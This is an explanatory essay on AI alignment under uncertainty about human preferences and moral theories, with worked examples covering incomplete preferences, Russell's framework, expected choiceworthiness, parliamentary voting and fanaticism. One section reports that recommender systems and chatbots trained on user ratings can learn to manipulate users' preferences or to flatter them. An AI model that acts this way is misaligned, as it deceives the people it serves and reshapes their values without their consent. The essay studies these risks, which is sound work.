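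The system will also overestimate the value of asking her. It expects a utility of 10 if it learns which function is the true one and 6.5 if it acts now, so it values her answer at 3.5. But she has no settled preference to report. If the system presses her until she picks a function, it will treat her choice as a preference she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that machines that rank options for people who haven't ranked them might steer those people towards particular careers or forms of society.

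Laboratory experiments suggest that such gaps are real, and that people can rank most options but not all. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the subjects behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts, and choice mistakes could not explain the pattern. The experiment used gambles with unclear odds, so the gaps may have come more from unsettled beliefs than from unsettled tastes. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could put off choosing. Most of those who put off a choice departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating occasionally, and incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

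### Forced choices look like mistakes

Developers often train AI systems on comparisons in which a person has to pick one of two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* examines what happens when the person can't compare them. Suppose the would-be emigrant has to say "stay" or "move" on many occasions. Each time, she gives the freedom function a weight w and the security function a weight 1 − w. Her weight averages 0.5 but varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She says "stay" when

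10w + 2(1 − w) > 2w + 9(1 − w), which means w > 7/15, or about 0.47.

She therefore says "stay" about 63% of the time and "move" the other 37%. A system that models her with a single utility function will treat many of her answers as mistakes.

The noisy choice model can match these percentages if staying is valued 0.5 higher than moving and the temperature is about 0.94. But it then predicts that she would choose the worse job abroad over the better one about a quarter of the time. She would never do that, because both of her functions rank the better job higher.

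Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who chooses this way looks error-prone to the machine, and that her answers look noisier when her utility functions conflict. They therefore consider the usual way of collecting comparisons flawed from the start. The apparent errors also affect deference, since a machine that is certain about someone's utility won't defer to them if it thinks they make mistakes.

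Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable. In a simulation, a learner recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. If the person is rational and can decline to rank options, no alternative beats deferring to them on every utility function. But when there are several utility functions, the same may be true of acting at once, so the guarantee also depends on what the machine does when no option beats the others on every function. Benavoli and colleagues assume it does nothing.

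### Preferences that form while people choose

People who have to choose may settle their preferences by choosing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* reports some evidence that its forced-choice subjects learned their own preferences during the experiment, without new outside information. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of similar findings. After choosing, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Their preferences can also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

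People are also more favourable to a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Suppose a patient accepts an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, but refuses it when told that 10% die. A system could assume that one description distorts her true preference, but her choices don't show which. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) takes such reversals as a sign that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. If that is right, a system that chooses the wording can also determine what the patient decides.

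The patient still has preferences. She presumably wants to live, however the doctor puts the question, but she may not have settled how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling how people get from their values to a preference. In their model, a person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to them, weighs those values against one another where they can, and then decides. The person's preferences can have gaps where they can't weigh one value against another.

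If an assistant knew that the patient cared most about staying independent, it could help her think about a treatment she had never heard of, while a record of her past choices might be little help. Her choices alone may also reveal too little about her values, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest drawing on language models, which seem to approximate the meaning of many value words.

### Preferences that the machine can change

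Some people have clear preferences that later change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later orders it to help her buy fast food. Russell is one of the paper's authors. In their model, the person's reward function depends on θ, which here stands for everything about their state of mind that affects how they judge events. The machine's action a can change both the state of the world s and the person's θ, with probability

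T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times. Designers have to decide whose scores count.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, and the first showing scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each showing at +100. Suppose there are five rounds and doing nothing scores 0:

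| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 |

A system that serves Bob's present self in each round will change him, because the later rewards outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn from clicks have this kind of incentive to change their users. Serving Bob's final self is worse, because his earlier self's objections no longer count. Training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its answers is similar to serving the final self, and can reward flattery.

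A system that served Bob's original preferences would preserve the bad ones too. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them unhappy later. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant gets him to become one, and he then dislikes the life. A system that served his original ambition would keep him writing anyway.

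We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are bad. If the example involved piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the table would be the same, but most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the right objective may depend on facts about the case that its mathematical structure leaves out.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans helps in Bob's case, because with only one or two rounds it gains nothing by changing him. But it makes the clickbait problem worse, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait without accounting for the trust it will lose later.

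Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the system act only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to inaction. This applies the unanimity rule for incomplete preferences to one person's possible selves. It is safe but very restrictive. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing, but it would also withhold the piano lessons.

The paper compares eight objectives, and each either risks undesirable influence or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. Better inference wouldn't solve the problem, because in the analysis the machine is given every reward function and how each action would change the person. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

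### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should stop treating preferences as what a general assistant ultimately serves. They call the usual approach "preferentist", and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the label and describes the approach as still dominant. One defence of that approach is to serve the preferences a person would have if they were better informed and had thought harder. This works when people change their minds because they learn something, but it gives no guidance when someone takes up a new way of life or gets used to oppressive conditions, because the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

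They propose norms suited to the machine's social role instead. A good general assistant would:

- avoid assuming that it knows what its user wants
- help with hard choices without pretending to know which option is better
- let the user's values develop without manipulating them
- refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

Learning a reward function would still suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against price or time against comfort.

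Spizzirri's objection goes further. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. On this view, a system that moderates online content can't discover the correct weights for free expression and user safety, because there aren't any. Designers can score the two values separately, but the system still has to remove a post or leave it up. Spizzirri argues that it must then use some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking about every decision is impractical.

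The best reply for a preference-based approach is to have the machine consider a third hypothesis, that the would-be emigrant has both the freedom function and the security function. If she remains torn after hearing about the better job, the machine should give that hypothesis more weight, stop pressing her for an answer and help her think the choice through. This answers Spizzirri's complaint that the machine can't doubt whether she has a single utility function. The machine also still has a reason to ask in the many cases where people know what they want.

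An arbitrary choice is also less troubling if neither option is worse, provided the machine keeps track of what it has turned down. Otherwise it could swap the better job for staying, then swap staying for the worse job. She couldn't rank the options in either swap, but she would end up with a job she likes less than the one she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a rule that prevents this by forbidding the machine to accept any option worse than one it has already rejected.

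Role-based norms don't remove the need to weigh values either. Spizzirri notes that telling a machine to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between those goals without resolving it. Preference uncertainty also remains, because the good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe still has to learn each user's preferences.

The reply is weakest when the machine can influence people's preferences. A machine could ask people how they would like their preferences to change, but those wishes can also conflict, and the machine could influence them too. Kanwal and Tran would allow only changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation. Somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation before the machine starts learning. The preferences it later observes can't justify that decision if it helped produce those preferences.

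## How does uncertainty about preferences differ from uncertainty about morality?

Whether a machine may influence what someone wants is a moral question, and a complete record of that person's wishes wouldn't answer it. The same is true of some everyday requests. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read her brother Bob's private messages to find out whether he has started gambling again. The assistant knows exactly how much this matters to her, how much Bob would object, and that he will never find out. Most people would say that reading the messages wrongs Bob. The assistant may still be unsure how serious the wrong is, or whether Alice's worry could justify it, and learning more about their wishes wouldn't help.

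Alice then asks the assistant to order a dessert for her own birthday. Everyone agrees that the choice should depend on her tastes, but she has never tried durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others compare to sewage. The assistant only has to work out what she would like, and moral theory doesn't help with that.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define their subject as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. What Alice likes is a descriptive matter, even though it concerns something she values, so uncertainty about her dessert preference isn't moral uncertainty under this definition. A person can also value things that have no value under their own moral theory. In *Value uncertainty*, a self-described classical utilitarian admits to valuing more than the wellbeing of conscious beings.

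Some writers on AI use "moral uncertainty" more loosely, for any agent that is unsure of its utility function. By this definition, an assistant unsure whether to choose coffee or tea is morally uncertain. The mathematics is the same whatever the candidate functions represent, but the loose usage makes it easy to assume that a machine that has learned what people want has also learned what is right.

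### What could settle the question

To learn which dessert Alice prefers, the assistant can use what she eats and what she says, though she may not know herself. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives two reasons why people can be unsure of their own preferences. They may lack evidence, which they could get by tasting durian or by comparing their DNA with that of people who love it. Or they may be unable to work out the consequences, like a Go player who can't tell which of two positions she prefers. A machine that detected a genetic dislike of durian could predict Alice's taste better than she could. Her preference would still be a fact about her, and her first mouthful could prove the prediction wrong.

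No experience of that sort would show whether it is morally acceptable for the assistant to read Bob's messages. People argue about such questions by comparing cases, such as opening someone's letters, and by looking for principles that fit their intuitions about those cases. Their behaviour is poor evidence of what is right, since reading a brother's messages could be wrong even if most people would do it given the chance. Their considered judgements are better evidence, but those conflict.

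Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, regard moral uncertainty as the rational response to moral disagreement. They add that we are unsure whether there is a moral truth independent of anyone's mind, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether any method could find it. Disagreement about whether durian tastes good does not call for the same uncertainty, because two people who disagree can both be right about their own tastes.

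The contrast in evidence isn't perfect, because someone working through a moral argument might resolve their uncertainty by thinking, as the Go player does. A machine could therefore gain by reflecting before it acts, much as it gains by asking. But unlike Go players, who can use the rules to determine who has won, philosophers have no agreed test for when a moral argument has succeeded.

Philosophers also dispute whether moral doubt should affect choices at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the view that an agent should respond to uncertainty about ordinary facts but not about basic moral principles. One argument for this view is that moral ignorance doesn't excuse wrongdoing. The assistant has an excuse for serving Alice the wrong dessert if nobody could have known about her allergy, but it may have none if it reads Bob's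 messages because it has sincerely concluded that privacy doesn't matter. Critics reply that nobody can consult the true principles directly, so an agent can only act on its uncertain beliefs. This reply seems decisive for designers, who have to decide how the machine will act even though they can't consult the true principles either.

### Satisfying preferences is already a moral theory

Russell's machine has one objective, to realise human preferences. It is uncertain what those preferences are but certain that satisfying them is what matters. Russell acknowledges that this approach is roughly the utilitarianism of the economist John Harsanyi, who held that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for that person. When people's wants conflict, Russell's starting point is to add up everyone's utility with equal weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify a similar standard in much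 alignment research, which is that a machine serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

The assumption affects how the machine treats moral rules. Russell would have it give some finite weight to a rule that people believe in, because breaking the rule makes them unhappy. If nobody cared about the rule, the machine would give it no weight. A morally uncertain machine could still give it some weight, because the rule might be correct.

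Preferences also don't determine how many people there should be. A machine advising on climate policy might recommend measures that change the size of the population, and people who never exist have no preferences to satisfy. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick favoured the population with the greatest total happiness. Derek Parfit showed that this view can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one.

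Gardels quotes Russell's view that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, though population size could be an exception. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wants people to resolve such questions before they entrust momentous decisions to machines. He doubts that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories as forecasters do to tomorrow's weather. But if a decision can't wait, a machine without such probabilities will still act on some moral assumption, and its designers may not have noticed which one.

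### Sadism, pride and envy

Russell imagines a robot whose owner, Harriet, enjoys other people's suffering. A robot loyal only to her would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt them, then tell her about it so that she could enjoy it. Counting everyone's preferences helps, because the victims' suffering then counts against the plan, but it may not help enough. If hurting Bob lowers his utility by 10 units and gives each of 20 spectators 1 unit, the total is +10, so a machine that maximizes the total should hurt him.

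Russell, following Harsanyi, proposes leaving such preferences out, which changes the total to −10. Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person can't create a duty to help them hurt another. Russell thinks designers may reasonably put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice" here. In his model, Alice's utility is her own wellbeing, w_A, plus a caring factor c times Bob's wellbeing, w_B. She cares about Bob if c is positive and is indifferent to him if c is zero. If c is negative, she gains from his losses even when they bring her nothing else, which Russell calls negative altruism.

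Envy and pride have a similar effect, and Russell considers them much more common than sadism. Suppose Alice also cares about the gap between her wellbeing and Bob's, with strength e:

u_A = w_A + c × w_B + e × (w_A − w_B) = (1 + e) × w_A + (c − e) × w_B.

The e in the last bracket gives Bob's wellbeing negative weight, as sadism would. In slides for a 2019 talk (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Russell lists pride and envy with sadism as preferences to "zero out". He is more hesitant in his book of the same year, where he says that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem and that a machine may be unable to separate them from caring.

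For example, if c is 0.5 and e is 0.25, Alice's utility is 1.25 × w_A + 0.25 × w_B, which equals 1.25 × (w_A + 0.2 × w_B). Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change any choice, so Alice behaves exactly like someone with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy. Once the machine removes the envy, it should treat Alice as caring about Bob at 0.5 and the other person at 0.2, but it can't distinguish the two from their choices.

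The decision to exclude these preferences comes from outside the preferences. Designers could try to avoid this by counting how much other people disapprove of sadism. Bob's protection would then depend on how many people disapproved and how strongly, and he would lose it in a cruel enough society. Harsanyi's argument is meant to protect him even there. Russell brings in a similar premise when he says that a person's right to life trumps, "every time", a religious belief that requires killing them. Adding up utilities doesn't guarantee this, because with enough believers, their combined preferences could outweigh one person's life.

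These premises are sensible, but others are harder to judge. Someone who wants a murderer to suffer in prison has a negative caring factor towards him. Whether that is malice or a sense of justice depends on the moral theory, and a designer may be unsure which theory is right.

### Putting both in one calculation

A machine could assign probabilities to moral theories as well as to people's utility functions. Let p(T) be the probability it gives to theory T. Let W_T(a; u1, …, un) be the choiceworthiness of act a, meaning how strongly T favours it, if people's utility functions are u1 to un. The value of a is then

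V(a) = Σ_T p(T) × E[W_T(a; u1, …, un)].

E is the average over the possible utility functions, weighted by the machine's probabilities for them, and over anything else the machine doesn't know about the results of the act. The formula accounts for preference uncertainty through this average and for moral uncertainty through the sum over theories. If the machine is certain of the theory that adds up everyone's utility, the formula reduces to E[u1(a) + … + un(a)], which is what Russell's utilitarian machine calculates. For a theory that forbids lying whatever anyone wants, W_T doesn't depend on the utility functions.

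*Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* gives a formula of the same form for uncertain outcomes. In its example, Devon is choosing between a fish curry, which he will probably enjoy more, and a tofu curry. He gives a 25% probability to a theory on which the suffering of fish matters and 75% to one on which it doesn't. The formula also includes the chance that each meal harms fish and the chance that he enjoys it. The fish curry scores −10.5 and the tofu 2.5, so the tofu is the better choice even though the fish curry is better under the more probable theory.

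The two kinds of uncertainty can also call for different investigations. Suppose Alice wants a live band at her party. She would gain 6, and her neighbour would lose either 2 or 8, with equal probability. Under one moral theory, gains and losses count equally. Under the other, a loss counts four times if the person who bears it hasn't agreed to it. The assistant gives the first theory a probability of 80% and the second 20%.

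| Value of booking the band | Neighbour loses 2 | Neighbour loses 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (80%) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Losses without consent count four times (20%) | −2 | −26 | −14 |
| Both theories, weighted by probability | 2.8 | −6.8 | −2 |

Not booking is worth 0, so the assistant shouldn't book the band on what it knows now. If it can ask the neighbour first, it should book only if the loss is 2, so asking is worth 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 on average. Finding out which theory is right, without asking the neighbour, would be worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because the assistant would book only under equal weights. Learning both would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6, so once the neighbour has answered, resolving the moral question adds just 0.2. With Bob's messages, resolving the moral question is worth more than asking about preferences, because the assistant has nothing left to learn about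 anyone's wishes.

The answer depends on how we compare the two theories' numbers. The second theory could equally give the neighbour's loss a weight of 1 and Alice's gain a weight of 1/4. It would rank every option as before, but its average for booking would be −3.5 instead of −14. The total would then be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.1, so the assistant should book the band.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), this problem of scale is what separates moral uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty about rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one remedy, which is to find something both theories value and assume they value it equally, as the table does with Alice's enjoyment. This is difficult for theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

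Comparing people raises a similar problem, because Alice's 6 and the neighbour's 8 may not be in the same units. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that if one person felt everything a thousand times more intensely than another, nobody could tell. Russell, however, suspects that people's scales rarely differ by very large factors, and he suggests comparing their brain responses or how long each would wait at an airport for a treat. Nobody has a similar way to compare two moral theories.

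### If morality depends on what people want

The formula keeps the probabilities of moral theories separate from those of utility functions. That is reasonable if learning what people want reveals nothing about what is right, but according to some accounts of what morality is, rightness depends on human attitudes.

According to *normative extrapolated volition*, what is right is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. Moral uncertainty is then uncertainty about these idealised preferences. Everyday helpfulness already involves a little idealisation. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, bringing lemonade serves what the friend would want if they could see inside the fridge. Someone who wants revenge on another family might lose that wish after a long talk about what revenge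 does to societies. On this account, if a trustworthy AI worked out that a person would stop wanting to eat cows after enough thought, that would be evidence about whether eating cows is right.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what people would want after such idealisation, to the extent that those wishes converge.

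Idealised preferences can differ greatly from present ones. Russell points out that nobody sensible today would adopt ancient Rome's taste for gladiatorial slaughter, and that future generations may find our treatment of animals repulsive. The machine he proposes follows people's current preferences and updates as they change. A machine serving idealised preferences would have to predict whether the Romans would still have wanted the games after hearing the slaves' side. As with the problem of manipulation, its designers would first have to decide which arguments give people good reasons and which persuade them without doing so.

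On this account, wanting something does not make it right. If someone took a pill that made them want to kill, killing would still be wrong, because "right" refers to the idealised wishes of their actual mind, not the altered one.

Many moral realists reject any such dependence. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes moral realism as the view that moral values hold independently of the nature of humans, extraterrestrials or AIs, much as a correct proof holds for anyone who checks it. If this view is right, the games would be wrong even if every Roman still wanted them after perfect reflection. *Normative extrapolated volition* also claims to be realist, but only in the weaker sense that there is a fact about what a person's idealised wishes would be.

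A standard objection to equating what is right with what we would want after reflection is that, even if we knew we would want something, whether it is right still seems to be a real question. The reply is that two things can be identical without obviously being so, and it may take a long argument to see that they are. This shows that the two could be identical, but gives no reason to believe they are.

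*Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension* challenges realists to explain how anyone can be confident that an independent moral truth exists while being unsure what it is. A realist could answer that someone who sees a large grey shape behind a bush can know it is an animal without knowing whether it is an elephant or a hippo. The post rejects the comparison between morality and established fields such as mathematics and chemistry because moral philosophers lack those fields' agreed methods for settling questions. It suggests that anti-realists can instead be uncertain about their idealised values, or have values that are partly undefined, in which case there may be no answer to find.

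Moral realists and people who think rightness consists in idealised human preferences could both want a machine to study people's considered judgements, since realists can treat those judgements as evidence of what is right. They would disagree if the machine produced a moral claim that no amount of reflection would lead anyone to accept. The claim must be false if rightness consists in idealised preferences, but it might be true if the realists are correct.

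## How should an agent choose when it is unsure which moral theory is right?

Alice's assistant has to decide whether to read Bob's messages even though philosophers haven't settled what makes an action right. If it assigns probabilities to several moral theories, it needs a rule that turns those probabilities into a choice. Catholic theologians argued about such rules in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenists told people to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive and allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. Philosophers have studied the problem systematically since Ted Lockhart published a book about it in 2000.

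### Six rules for one choice

Suppose the assistant can read Bob's messages, ask one of his friends whether he is gambling again, or leave the matter alone. It has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only welfare matters, meaning that it considers this theory 60% likely to be correct. It has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that gives great weight to privacy. The theories give the options these scores for choiceworthiness:

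| Option | Welfare theory (0.6) | Privacy theory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the messages | 10 | 0 |
| Ask a friend | 9 | 40 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 50 |

The main rules disagree about what the assistant should do, and one of them changes its answer if we multiply all the privacy scores by ten:

| Rule | Choice | Choice with privacy scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Read | Read |
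| My Favourite Option | Read | Read |
| Weighted Borda voting | Read | Read |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Ask | Leave alone |
| Variance normalisation | Ask | Ask |
| Parliament with proportional chances | Ask | Ask |

**My Favourite Theory** follows whichever theory has the highest credence. It ignores that asking a friend is nearly as good as reading the messages on the welfare theory and far better on the privacy theory. The result also depends on how we count theories. Suppose the welfare theory has two versions, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to people who are badly off, and the assistant has a credence of 0.3 in each. The privacy theory is now the favourite, so the assistant leaves Bob alone, even though it is as confident as before that only welfare matters. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, doesn't find this objection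 very worrying. He argues that a theory is weaker if it needs an arbitrary number to complete it, so a rule that disadvantages such a theory may be justified.

**My Favourite Option** picks the option most likely to be right. It differs from My Favourite Theory when several less probable theories agree. If the assistant had a credence of 0.4 in the welfare theory and 0.3 in each of two theories that favour leaving Bob alone, under this rule it would leave him alone. But the rule ignores how seriously wrong an option might be. Comparing options in pairs can also produce a cycle. If three equally probable theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A is probably better than B, B is probably better than C, and C is probably better than A.

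**Maximising expected choiceworthiness** weights each theory's scores by the agent's credence in it, as in the example of the live band at Alice's party:

- read: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- ask: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 40 = 21.4
- leave alone: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20

If we multiply the privacy scores by ten, the totals become 6, 165.4 and 200, so the answer again depends on how we compare the two theories' numbers.

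**Weighted Borda voting** avoids this problem by using only the order of the options. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The agent multiplies each theory's points by its credence in that theory and adds the results across theories. Reading the messages gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, asking gets 0, and leaving Bob alone gets −0.4.

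Adding an unattractive option can change which option wins. Suppose the assistant could also ask a second friend, which both theories rank just below asking the first. Reading the messages now scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, while asking the first friend scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, so the assistant switches from reading the messages to asking the first friend.

**Variance normalisation** divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which gives all the theories the same variance, and then calculates expected choiceworthiness. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Over these three options, the standard deviations are about 4.5 for welfare and 21.6 for privacy, so the totals are 1.33 for reading, 1.94 for asking and 0.93 for leaving Bob alone. Multiplying the privacy scores by ten also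 multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the totals stay the same.

Irrelevant options can affect the choice here too. Suppose the assistant could also post Bob's messages online, which scores −10 on the welfare theory and −1,000 on the privacy theory. The standard deviation of the privacy theory's scores rises to about 446, so its normalized gaps between the other options shrink almost to zero. The totals are now 0.74 for reading the messages and 0.70 for asking a friend, so the assistant reads the messages.

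The published proposal, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, avoids this by normalising over all possible options, not just those on offer. There are infinitely many possible options, so someone has to decide how to weight them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no principled way to do that.

### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom and Ord suggested in 2009 that an agent could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls this model under-specified, because the result depends so much on the procedure. If a simple majority decided about Bob, the welfare delegates would have no reason to compromise, and the assistant would read the messages.

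Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates don't reach a deal, there is a 60% chance that the assistant reads the messages and a 40% chance that it leaves Bob alone. This is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the welfare delegates and 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the privacy delegates. Asking a friend is worth more to both groups (9 and 40), so they should agree to it.

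Neither group needs to know how its points compare with the other's. Multiplying the privacy scores by ten turns 20 and 40 into 200 and 400, and the privacy delegates still prefer the deal. But this example is easy because it has only one compromise. With several, the delegates could agree that a deal was worthwhile but disagree about which one, and the assistant would need a theory of bargaining to choose a deal.

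Some decisions allow a simpler compromise. A donor with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours one charity and 0.4 in a theory that favours another could split the money 60–40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. The assistant can't divide its decision about Bob like this, because reading even 60% of his messages would invade his privacy.

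### What is a point worth?

MacAskill and colleagues choose among these rules according to how much information the theories provide. They maximise expected choiceworthiness by default and use another rule when the expectation isn't well defined. A theory may only rank options, or it may also determine how large the gap between two options is relative to the gap between two others. Even if every theory determines the relative size of its own gaps, an agent may have no way to compare a gap on one theory with a gap on another. Gustafsson likens the problem to exchange rates between currencies.

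Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* shows how much the exchange rate can matter. Suppose an agent is unsure between a theory that values total happiness and one that values average happiness, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If the current average is x, the policy raises the total by 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x and lowers the average by x/2. If we use these numbers as they stand, the policy has higher expected choiceworthiness unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what counts. We could multiply the average by some large number to make the theories more evenly matched, but nothing in either theory determines which number to use.

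Philosophers have proposed several ways to set the rate. Lockhart treats the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. Hedden objects that this doesn't allow a choice to matter more on one theory than on another. For example, the choice whether to create ten billion people on another planet, each very slightly less happy than people on Earth, might matter a great deal if total happiness counts but only a little if average happiness does. Lockhart's rule has to treat the stakes as equal.

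Another method, used in the party example, is to give the theories the same scores where they agree. Total and average happiness are equal in a world with one person, so we could give that world the same score on both theories. But the theories also agree about how to compare worlds that each contain two equally happy people. If everyone's happiness is 10, the average is 10 in both the one-person and the two-person world, but the total is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. We can make the scores match for one-person worlds or two-person worlds, but not both. Hedden concludes that agreement between theories doesn't fix the exchange rate.

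MacAskill and colleagues also suggest that all moral theories might use one universal scale of choiceworthiness. Gustafsson replies that this would only move the arbitrariness from the exchange rate between theories to the agent's credences. On such a scale, two versions of utilitarianism could always recommend the same actions even though everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so the agent's credences in them would be arbitrary.

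We can also set the exchange rate by working backwards from choices that seem right. Suppose the assistant's only options are to read the messages or leave Bob alone. On the original scores, it should leave him alone if its credence in the privacy theory is above 1/6. With the privacy scores multiplied by ten, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. So if we can say how probable the privacy theory must be before the assistant should leave Bob alone, we can calculate the exchange rate. Hedden finds this unsatisfying because he wanted the rule to tell him what to do in such cases, and he has few intuitions about them. Designers are in a better position to use the method, because they can discuss test cases, choose a rate, and check what it implies in other cases.

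Some theories don't fit on such a scale. Many people believe that giving a large sum to charity is admirable but that keeping the money is also permissible. If giving gets a higher score than keeping, an agent certain of this view would have to give. Hedden points out that if the two get equal scores, the slightest credence in a mildly selfish theory would make keeping the money the only acceptable choice. A theory that forbids any risk of murder, however small, doesn't fit either, because no finite score for murder represents it.

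*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) recommends comparing theories by what they have in common, including the reasons behind their scores, instead of applying one method to them all. This works well for two theories that agree about the value of happiness but disagree about whether beauty also matters. An agent using this approach could compare some pairs of theories and not others, which probably reflects its situation accurately.

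### When an improbable theory takes over

A theory with very high stakes can determine an agent's choice even when the agent considers it almost certainly false, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person. Four people live in the left room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. It has a credence of 0.01 in a duty to save anyone in immediate danger.

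| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty to rescue (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory it considers 99% likely to be correct. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness always allows this kind of result. Whatever theories and options an agent starts with, a new theory can determine the ranking at any credence, however small, if its scores are extreme enough.

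They offer two alternatives. One discards extreme scores from theories whose combined credence is below a set limit, then averages the rest. With a limit of 10%, the robot discards the duty to rescue and goes left. But if its credence in that duty were 11%, the duty's score would stay in the average and dominate again. The other alternative ranks options by their median score, weighted by credence, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it is never fanatical. However, a theory with a credence above 50% then decides every choice, however much is at stake under the other theories. Alice's assistant would read Bob's messages, as it would under My Favourite Theory.

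The robot's problem depends on the number 10,000. Szabo and colleagues assume that both theories' scores are already on the same scale. If we instead normalised their variances over these two options, the two gaps would be equal and the robot would go left. It is hard to tell whether a small credence has too much influence until we know how a point on one theory's scale compares with a point on the other's.

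Fanaticism also arises when the agent is certain about morality but unsure about the facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong argument for accepting it in that case. Suppose an agent can either benefit one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit each. Each person would prefer the second option, because it gives them the same chance of a larger benefit. Choosing it means giving up a guaranteed benefit to one person for a tiny chance of an enormous total benefit, and we can make that chance as small as we like by adding more people.

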